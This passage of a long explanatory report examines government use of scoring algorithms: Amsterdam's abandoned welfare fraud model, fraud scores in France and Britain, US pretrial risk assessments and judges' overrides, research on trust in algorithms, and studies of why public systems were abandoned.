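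Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The model therefore overestimated how many people needed investigating, which the city could have fixed fairly easily by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

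Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another twelve months to work on the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found the bias very hard to justify. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. The entry still lists among the model's advantages that it treats groups more equally than staff do and judges applications better, though the pilot had contradicted both claims.

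### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's trial can be read as a success. The city decided beforehand what it would measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, and dropped it when it failed, without a lawsuit or the fall of a government. It also let outsiders test the system, more willingly than any other city had. By contrast, the tax authority used its childcare model for years without assessing the risk of discrimination, and Rotterdam did not use its own test.

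People who favour this reading still tend to regret how the pilot ended, because stopping it returned the decision to caseworkers whom the city had just found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, one of the developers, described this outcome as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has repeatedly postponed it.

The other reading is that the goal was wrong from the start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI in pursuit of a fundamentally bad idea. He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues more generally that bias audits draw attention to differences between groups and away from questions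 such as whether a system should exist and whether people can contest its results. He counts the childcare scandal among the cases whose root problem was the lack of such protections. Adding them may not win people over, however, since in research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

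As the second reading suggests, the safeguards could measure whether Smart Check was biased and accurate, but not whether the city should score every applicant to find the 3 percent. The Participation Council was the only official body to press that question, and it had no power to stop the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin. If the model had passed its tests, Amsterdam would probably be using it today despite the objections of the people it scored.

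But the Participation Council's argument about the 3 percent also applies to the caseworkers, whose investigations mostly found nothing either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, accepts this and says the old process was always discriminatory. If she is right, dropping the algorithm left most of her complaint unresolved.

Other Dutch agencies still profile people. The government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism partly because of the childcare scandal, and in May 2026 the commission called for a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until there are proper safeguards. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the commission complained that politicians treat each case as an isolated incident and never settle whether profiling is acceptable at all.

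### Fraud scores in France and Britain

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used a risk score since about 2010 to choose which of the millions of households it pays should be checked. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024, campaign organisations asked the French Council of State to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. Pulitzer Center described the case as still under way in June 2025.

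Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model, rolled out in 2022, to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for a new claimant's first payment, usually five weeks, so a wrongful flag can delay money for people who have nothing else to live on. The department's own analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, found significant differences in how the model treated people depending on their age, nationality and whether they were disabled. The analysis did not test for differences by race or sex.

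Amsterdam abandoned its model because of differences like these. The British department kept using its own, arguing that there was no immediate cause for concern because an official always makes the final decision.

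## Risk scores for pretrial release in American courts

Like British welfare officials, American judges who receive a defendant's risk score before trial still make the final decision. Researchers have found that judges often depart from the scores, and that most judges in one large city would have made better predictions by following them.

### Home, bail or jail

After an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial, usually in a hearing that lasts a few minutes. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, sometimes with conditions such as regular contact with an officer. The judge can also set *money bail*, a sum that the defendant deposits to leave jail and gets back by attending court. People who cannot afford the deposit can pay a company a non-refundable fee, often about 10 percent of the bail, to guarantee it. In some cases the judge can order detention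 with no option to pay.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A richer man with the same record and charges could have gone home. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and jailed defendants are more likely to plead guilty.

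Reformers in the 2010s wanted courts to base pretrial release on how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit a crime, instead of on how much money he had. The Vera Institute of Justice, a reform group, had already developed one of the first pretrial scoring tools in the early 1960s, according to The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. Reformers also hoped that scores would make judges less cautious about releasing defendants. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have returned to court without incident.

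### Nine facts and three scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most widely used tools. Its developer, a philanthropic foundation, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The PSA uses nine facts to predict three outcomes: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports the tool, gives all the points:

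| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | | | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour (less serious) conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier felony (serious) conviction | | 1 | |
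| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions: one or two / three or more | | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | 2 | |

The table has more than nine rows because two of the facts have extra versions. A computer converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. Four or more points in the last column produce a "violence flag".

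Suppose police arrest Owen, who is 22, for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed a hearing fourteen months ago. He has no history of violence and has never received a jail sentence.

- For a missed hearing, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the hearing he missed. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4.
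- For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5.
- For a new violent arrest, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, so he has no violence flag.

Owen's new-arrest score would have been 4 if he had been 23, or 3 if prosecutors had dropped his pending charge the day before his arrest. That charge adds more to the score than anything else, although no court has found him guilty of it. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) also counts a missed hearing even if the court later dismissed the case.

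The tool leaves out some facts that might seem relevant. Staff may not use anything the defendant tells them, and *Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a presentation by San Luis Obispo County Probation in California, says the PSA ignores unemployment and homelessness. Owen's lawyer can check the scores because courts must list each factor's result on every report under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022). The Dutch state refused to give this kind of information about SyRI even to judges.

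Each local court system writes its own *release conditions matrix*, a table that matches scores like Owen's to recommended conditions. One county might release him with text-message reminders, while another might require weekly meetings with an officer. Court systems therefore make the policy choice about how much risk to accept when they write the matrix, but the judge can depart from it. The violence flag needs particular care because violent arrests before trial are rare, so most of the people it flags will be false positives, as with the Dutch fraud scores.

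### What better predictions could achieve

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for using predictions. They trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand New York City cases and simulated releases that followed its predictions. In the simulation, the courts could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. They could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

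"Crime" in the headline figures mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law directed judges to consider. The paper also reports reductions in other categories, including violent crime.

The main difficulty, as with the hostel's score, was that some outcomes were missing, here those of the jailed defendants. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that weren't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, a model based only on their records would underestimate the danger of releasing them.

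The researchers avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so both groups of judges saw similar defendants on average. If lenient judges release 850 of every 1,000 defendants and strict judges release 750, the researchers know how all 850 behaved after release. They can use the model to select the 100 with the highest predicted risk for jail, then compare the remaining 750 with the 750 whom the strict judges released. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The model did better than the strict judges.

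The headline figures required more assumptions, because the simulation could also release people whom even lenient judges had jailed. For these people, the researchers used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, then checked how much the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones. The gains held under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

These are estimates of what a court could gain by following a sophisticated model. They do not apply to the PSA, which uses much less information, or to a court where judges can ignore the prediction.

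### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky had used pretrial scores since 1976. In the version in force from March 2011, defendants with up to 5 points were rated low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 or more high. Judges saw the risk level but not the points. About 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could still set it.

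Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what followed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Kentucky's switch from its own tool to the PSA in 2013 did not stop the decline.

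The effect on how many defendants left jail was smaller. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4. Some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have found the money anyway. Stevenson also found that missed hearings and arrests before trial increased somewhat in Kentucky, whereas the New York simulation had suggested that courts could release more people without such increases.

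The early effect was still substantial, and better predictions do not seem to explain it. The law changed the recommendation but not how staff calculated the scores, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared moderate-risk defendants just below the cut-off, who now received a recommendation of no money bail, with high-risk defendants just above it, who did not. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk level, she estimated that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in these borderline cases.

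Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no recorded risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points. She argues that the recommendation protected judges, who could blame the legislature if a defendant whom the law recommended releasing then committed a crime. Her data end in 2013, before most of the effect wore off.

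Judges did not extend this leniency equally. Albright found that they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level. The difference was concentrated among people at moderate risk, for whom a judge could more easily justify either decision. Stevenson found that judges in rural, mostly white counties changed their habits more than judges elsewhere, so white defendants across the state gained more from the law, even without different treatment within any one courtroom. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reported that where people lived still affected whether they stayed in jail, and that judges set money bail in nearly 60 percent of cases.

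Unlike the organ staff's quiet bypass, the Kentucky judges' overrides of the recommendation were lawful, and the law did not limit how often judges could override it.

### Are the overrides any good?

A judge can override a score because she predicts the defendant's behaviour differently, or because she will tolerate less risk than the people who wrote the recommendation. Low release rates in Kentucky do not show which reason applies. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge does not look skilled merely because she jails more people. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, the paper estimates how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had chosen the same percentage.

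The study covered a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to introduce a pretrial score. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

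The other tenth of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. The skilled judges were no more experienced than the others, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

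These results are fairly strong evidence against letting judges override the score without limit, at least in that city. They do not justify making the score binding, because that would also prevent overrides by the judges who improve on it. A court could instead measure each judge's accuracy and restrict overrides by the less accurate ones, but I know of no easy way to persuade elected judges to accept this.

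Research elsewhere reaches similar but less damning conclusions. A New York study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, estimates that at least 20 percent of judges systematically mispredict defendants' behaviour. In sentencing, where judges also receive scores, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration, because their effect depended so much on judges' discretion.

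### New Jersey changed the law as well

New Jersey introduced the PSA statewide in January 2017 as part of a larger reform. Voters had amended the state constitution in 2014 so that judges could detain dangerous defendants without bail. In return, a new law made money bail a last resort, and judges almost stopped using it. Prosecutors had to request a hearing to keep someone in jail, and the state had to try detained defendants within set deadlines. A new agency supervised defendants after their release.

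The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Much of the fall came in 2016, before the law took effect, as police and courts prepared for it. The state's courts reported that attendance at hearings fell from about 93 to 89 percent and that new arrests for serious offences rose by about one percentage point. Black people made up 54 percent of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018, although about 3,000 fewer were in jail in 2018.

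New Jersey's results were much better than Kentucky's, but they are weak evidence of the PSA's own effect. A Kentucky judge who distrusted a score could set money bail without any further procedure. In New Jersey, money bail had almost disappeared, and keeping someone in jail required a prosecutor's request and a hearing. The state might have achieved much of the reduction with these rules alone.

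### A leading supporter withdraws

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a national reform group, had helped courts adopt risk scores, but it changed its position on 7 February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) argued that the tools could no longer be part of the solution because their data reflected racism in policing and the courts. A few weeks earlier, Ohio's Supreme Court had dropped a proposal to provide risk scores to every judge in the state.

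Owen's case illustrates the objection. The PSA predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. If police stop people more often in Owen's neighbourhood, he is more likely to have a pending charge and to be arrested again if he goes home. The score may then predict his next arrest accurately but overstate how much more crime he commits than someone who lives elsewhere. The institute later added, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, that the tools were poor at predicting behaviour.

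The association of pretrial agencies, NAPSA, disagrees, and its *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) reports that most studies found no bias in the tools. Such studies typically check whether people with the same score are arrested or miss hearings at the same rate in each racial group, and a tool can pass that test even if the arrests are unfair. But judges without a score see the same criminal records, and the evidence from Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city suggests that many of them add biases of their own. The institute's argument therefore gives good reason to distrust arrest data, but less reason to prefer judges' unaided decisions.

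### California keeps money bail

California came close to replacing money bail altogether. Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018, would have released most people facing misdemeanour charges automatically. People facing less serious felony charges could have argued for release before a judge, who would have received a risk score. Those accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* explains that the bail industry gathered enough signatures to suspend the law until voters decided on it.

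In the November 2020 referendum, Proposition 25, 56 percent of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The bail companies, which had an obvious financial interest, opposed the law, and law enforcement groups mostly did too. Human Rights Watch and part of the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, HuffPost reported. Many progressives wanted to end money bail but feared that risk scores and wider judicial discretion would put more people in jail.

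Voters could not choose to abolish money bail without also accepting the scores, so the result does not show how many objected to the algorithm. Rejecting the law left in place money bail, which most of the law's progressive opponents also wanted to end. The courts provided some relief. The California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25's Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* notes that the *Humphrey* ruling requires judges to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail.

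Scores also remained in use in California after the vote. Many counties had already been using them, and San Luis Obispo's probation office was presenting the PSA six months later.

### Where courts use scores in 2026

Many states still use risk scores, though there is no official national count. Based on a 2018 document, Albright reports that more than 40 counties use the PSA. The real number is probably much higher, because Kentucky adopted the tool statewide and alone has 120 counties. Courts are also still investing in the PSA. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested how well it works on local cases in South Dakota. The federal courts have their own pretrial score.

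Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023 but did not replace it with a risk score. Its judges may consult a score, but the law forbids them to detain anyone because of the score alone. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended money bail and to identify federal funds that the government could withhold from them. The order does not address algorithms, and courts that keep money bail can go on using scores alongside it.

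## What made the handovers acceptable

A handover depends on the institution wanting the algorithm, its staff following it, and the people affected putting up with the results. Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a risk level, but many judges soon returned to their old habits.

### The reasons institutions had

Scarcity was probably the most persuasive reason for accepting the handovers. A donated heart can go to only one patient, and popular schools in Chile and degrees in France had fewer places than applicants, so any method would have disappointed somebody. Anyone who objected to the algorithm had to say whom they would turn away instead. In England, top grades were scarce in a looser sense, because pupils needed them to compete for university places. Scarcity could not justify Robodebt, because nobody else was waiting for the $5,850 that the department demanded from Mia.

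Supporters of the British liver score, the American pretrial scores and Amsterdam's Smart Check promised better predictions. Robodebt appealed mainly for financial reasons, and speed mattered most in organ allocation.

Levy and colleagues explain why American local governments find such promises especially attractive. Their funding from higher levels of government has shrunk, and many states limit the taxes they can raise. Voters can also trace their decisions to a single office or even a single person, so they welcome a method that looks objective. Levy and colleagues quote Virginia Eubanks, a critic of automated welfare, who argues that algorithms turn political questions about what people owe one another into questions of efficiency, such as how to "divert the ineligible". The Australian and Dutch governments approached welfare in this way.

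Institutions seldom say that they want protection from blame, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Kentucky's judges became more lenient even towards defendants who were obviously low risk, apparently because the law's recommendation protected them from blame. It is less clear that an algorithm protects an institution from public blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that respondents did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when an official did. Boris Johnson called the grading model a mutant, but MPs still questioned the regulator that had built it.

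### Porter's argument about distrust

Several institutions turned to rules because outsiders distrusted the people who had been deciding. The historian Theodore Porter developed a general argument about this in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restates it briefly in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Members of a close-knit group can rely on one another's judgement without spelling out their reasons, but outsiders can't, so they ask for explicit rules and numbers. Experts in a weak position have to comply. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. By that definition, a profession that must calculate by fixed rules has little power, however technical its work.

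One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law let the Corps build a flood-control project only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. The calculations could be loose at first, because the members of Congress who reviewed them wanted projects for their own districts. But railways and electricity companies, which disliked public competition, sent representatives to hearings to attack the figures. The Corps also fought another federal agency for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. They eventually had to adopt uniform methods and give up some of their independence. In Porter's account, the engineers adopted strict rules because powerful rivals had stopped accepting their judgement, not out of a love of numbers.

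The American organ list fits this argument well. After the Seattle committee and the televised appeals for organs, a published ranking gave strangers a reason to trust the system. Porter's definition of an elite also helps explain who kept discretion. Surgeons could still refuse any organ and judges could still override pretrial scores, while procurement staff, who have less prestige, had to follow the list.

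Chile also fits Porter's argument, which implies that politicians will give schools more discretion when they distrust them less. Congress took admissions away from schools that had defied a ban on selection, and a government that trusts schools more now wants to give them back some discretion.

A recent survey suggests that distrust affects individual opinions in a similar way. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports on 11,000 people in eight European countries. The researchers asked them how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring. Half answered about human recruiters first, and they judged AI more favourably than the other half did, although they had learned nothing new about it.

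Robodebt does not fit this pattern, because the department adopted it to save money. Claimants and voters had not complained that compliance officers used too much judgement, and nobody outside government had asked for a formula. In Porter's examples, a rule restrains the institution that adopts it and gives opponents something to check. Income averaging did the opposite, since the department did not mention it in its letters and used it to shift the burden of proof to claimants.

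Porter's theory is about distrust of the people in charge, so it would have to change a good deal to cover the officials' distrust of claimants. Distrust of claimants also drove the Dutch childcare model, which was equally secret. A secret formula cannot reassure outsiders, so Porter's argument explains the published rules much better than it explains either of these schemes.

### The record of statistical prediction

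Serious research supported the promise of accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations. The rules generally matched or beat the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises the research that followed. Robyn Dawes showed that even simple formulas, which just add up a few weighted facts, did better than experts at tasks such as clinical diagnosis. A later analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour found that algorithms were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and that experts seldom did better.

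The handovers were acceptable in large part because formulas are consistent. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas some judges in the mid-Atlantic study could become harsher because of another defendant's crime.

But these findings concern predictions, which someone can later compare with what happened. They cannot show which child deserves a place at a popular school, or whether a liver score should count five years of life or thirty.

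A rule that predicts better than people on average can still fail badly in an unusual case. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema on the same weekday most weeks. A formula would predict that he will go again, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg would not. The most accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have used information of this kind, but most people treat far too many cases as exceptions.

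The record of earlier formulas is also weak evidence of whether a particular new one works, as the disappointing fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam showed.

### Experiments on trusting algorithms

Meehl's fellow clinical psychologists met his findings with hostility and disbelief. Sixty years later, Dietvorst and colleagues tested one possible reason for such resistance. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Others made their own predictions and saw their own errors, and other groups saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

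People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. The same thing happened in a task about airline traffic, where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing their own mistakes put people off their own judgement less. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*.

Unrealistic expectations may contribute to it. In one version of the airline task, participants had to rank the 50 American states by passenger numbers. Those who had not yet seen results expected the model to get about 30 ranks exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but would have got about two.

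People are much more willing to use a model if they can adjust its predictions slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to predict pupils' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it. Of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose the model, and they moved its predictions by less than 5 points on average. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

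This is an argument for small, capped overrides, such as the exceptions the Chilean panel proposed for head teachers. Kentucky's unlimited overrides probably made the law easier for judges to accept, but let them undo most of its effect.

Other experiments find that people like algorithmic advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, and let them guess again. Half heard that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

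weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was advised 163 would lower the guess by 9 pounds for the algorithm and by 6 for other people. People also preferred the algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs and even romantic attraction. The 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict the result for attraction expected the opposite.

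The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's were choosing between a model and their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An institution may therefore find the public fairly receptive at first but its own experts resistant, because they see the algorithm's errors every day and it replaces their judgement.

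Most of these experiments offered a few dollars for a good guess. Someone waiting for a liver has far more at stake and usually cannot choose the method.

### What people think of AI in public decisions

More recent research covers government directly. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how officials or AI might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. Compared with descriptions of human officials, those that mentioned only AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also strengthened people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

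Some participants read an extra paragraph about one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI, that nobody could see how it made decisions, or that people could not effectively challenge it. Among these participants, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66 and 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency lead governments to use AI more widely until people notice what they have lost.

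The experiment probably overstates how strongly people would react in practice, because participants read warnings about AI but none about biased or overworked officials. The Exeter survey suggests that comparing AI with such officials affects people's answers.

People also accept AI more readily when an official is involved in the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decisions and consistently rejected decisions made entirely by AI.

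Average opinion can also hide the views of the people most affected. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI system that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons 5 points. In both countries, welfare claimants were almost 6 points less willing than others, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide.

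That gap is modest, but people who did not claim benefits consistently underestimated claimants' reluctance. In Britain, they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers, and those who knew a claimant were no more accurate. A government could therefore misjudge what claimants will accept if it consults the general public or relies on officials to guess.

*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. Parents rated a predictive algorithm as fairer than the alternatives, especially a lottery, which suggests that dislike of lotteries like the *tómbola* is not limited to Chile. Poorer and conservative parents put more faith in the personal knowledge of school counsellors and parents, while richer and liberal parents preferred the algorithm.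 After participants read about algorithmic bias, those whom the bias would harm most directly opposed the algorithm most strongly.

Personal experience may change political opinions less than the laboratory results suggest. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers took orders from either a human manager or an algorithm. The algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later neither good nor bad experiences had changed their views on AI in areas such as policing and welfare.

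### Whose agreement counted

In the seven cases, the institution, its staff and the people affected often disagreed about whether to accept the algorithm. Patients took part in the long debate over the American kidney rules, but procurement staff later began to skip the list. In Amsterdam, the official reviewers approved Smart Check, but the council of benefit recipients opposed it. Teachers in England supplied the rankings the grading model needed, but pupils rejected the results.

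Sometimes the people affected did not object because they did not know how the decisions were made. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to tolerate algorithms more readily when they cannot see the errors or the algorithm itself. Sarah Meredith could not object to the British liver score before she knew it existed, and most Robodebt claimants could not see the averaging. A small number of early complaints is therefore weak evidence that people accept an algorithm.

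The table shows the situation when each algorithm was in use. The entry for the Netherlands covers the childcare model, and the entry for American courts covers the Public Safety Assessment.

| Case | Who agreed to it | Was the rule public? | Could people appeal? | Who bore the errors or losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, United States | Congress and the transplant network, after public comment | Yes | Not in practice, because nobody told skipped patients | Patients on the list |
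| Livers, United Kingdom | The national transplant service, on a working group's advice | Partly; the policy did not show how much age counted | No | Younger patients and people with liver cancer |
| School places, Chile | Congress | Yes, and outsiders could reproduce the results | Only the ministry could make exceptions, often too late | Families without priority at popular schools |
| Exam grades, England | Ministers and the exam regulator | Yes, but in full only on results day | Only through the school, and not against the teachers' ranking | Pupils in large classes, especially strong pupils at schools with weak results |
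| Robodebt, Australia | Cabinet, on a proposal that did not mention averaging | No | Yes, but each ruling settled only one debt | People with irregular earnings |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | The tax authority | No | Yes, but the highest court upheld full repayment until 2019 | Parents, especially poorer and foreign ones |
| Pretrial release, United States | Legislatures and courts | Yes | The defence could check the points and argue for release | Defendants jailed needlessly, and victims of those released |

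A right of appeal and a public rule are much less useful separately than together. Robodebt claimants could go to a tribunal but were given no explanation of the debt. In England, the full grading formula was public, but pupils had no exam paper that could be re-marked.

The officials who agreed to use these algorithms seldom suffered from the errors. Judges are the closest to an exception, because the public may blame them when a defendant they release commits a crime. They also kept the most power to override the algorithms.

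## What triggered the reversals

Institutions rarely publish a full account of why they dropped an algorithm, and several causes usually overlap. Three studies have counted causes across dozens of systems. The seven cases are much better documented, so they can be used to test some of the explanations that the counts suggest.

### Three counts of abandoned systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61, just over half of them in policing and the courts. They recorded every reason that seemed to have contributed, so one system can appear in several rows:

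| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were a more common trigger than protest or bad press. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action were city councils passing bans, so that figure overstates the role of judges. Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have used. Governments had put 31 of the other 43 systems into use before cancelling them.

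*The Fall of an Algorithm* followed 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business. In 24 of them an owner had dropped the algorithm in at least one place, and the other 16 algorithms were still in use. The researchers divide a typical campaign into six phases. Critics discover the algorithm or its harm (*discovery*), investigate it (*diagnosis*) and publicise what they find (*dissemination*). They then argue with the owner (*dialogue*), who keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm (*decision*). The last phase, *death*, covers what happens after an owner abandons an algorithm, such as whether anyone reopens old decisions.

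Pittsburgh went through most of these phases. In February 2017 the city began testing software that predicted where crimes would happen. It didn't tell residents, who could learn of the test only in October 2018, when the university researchers who ran it published a paper. Students requested the records, and in June 2020 they gathered 3,600 signatures against the software. The city replied that the test had ended, and its council banned predictive policing that September. Other campaigns skipped or repeated phases, so the phases are more useful for describing a campaign than for predicting how it will end.

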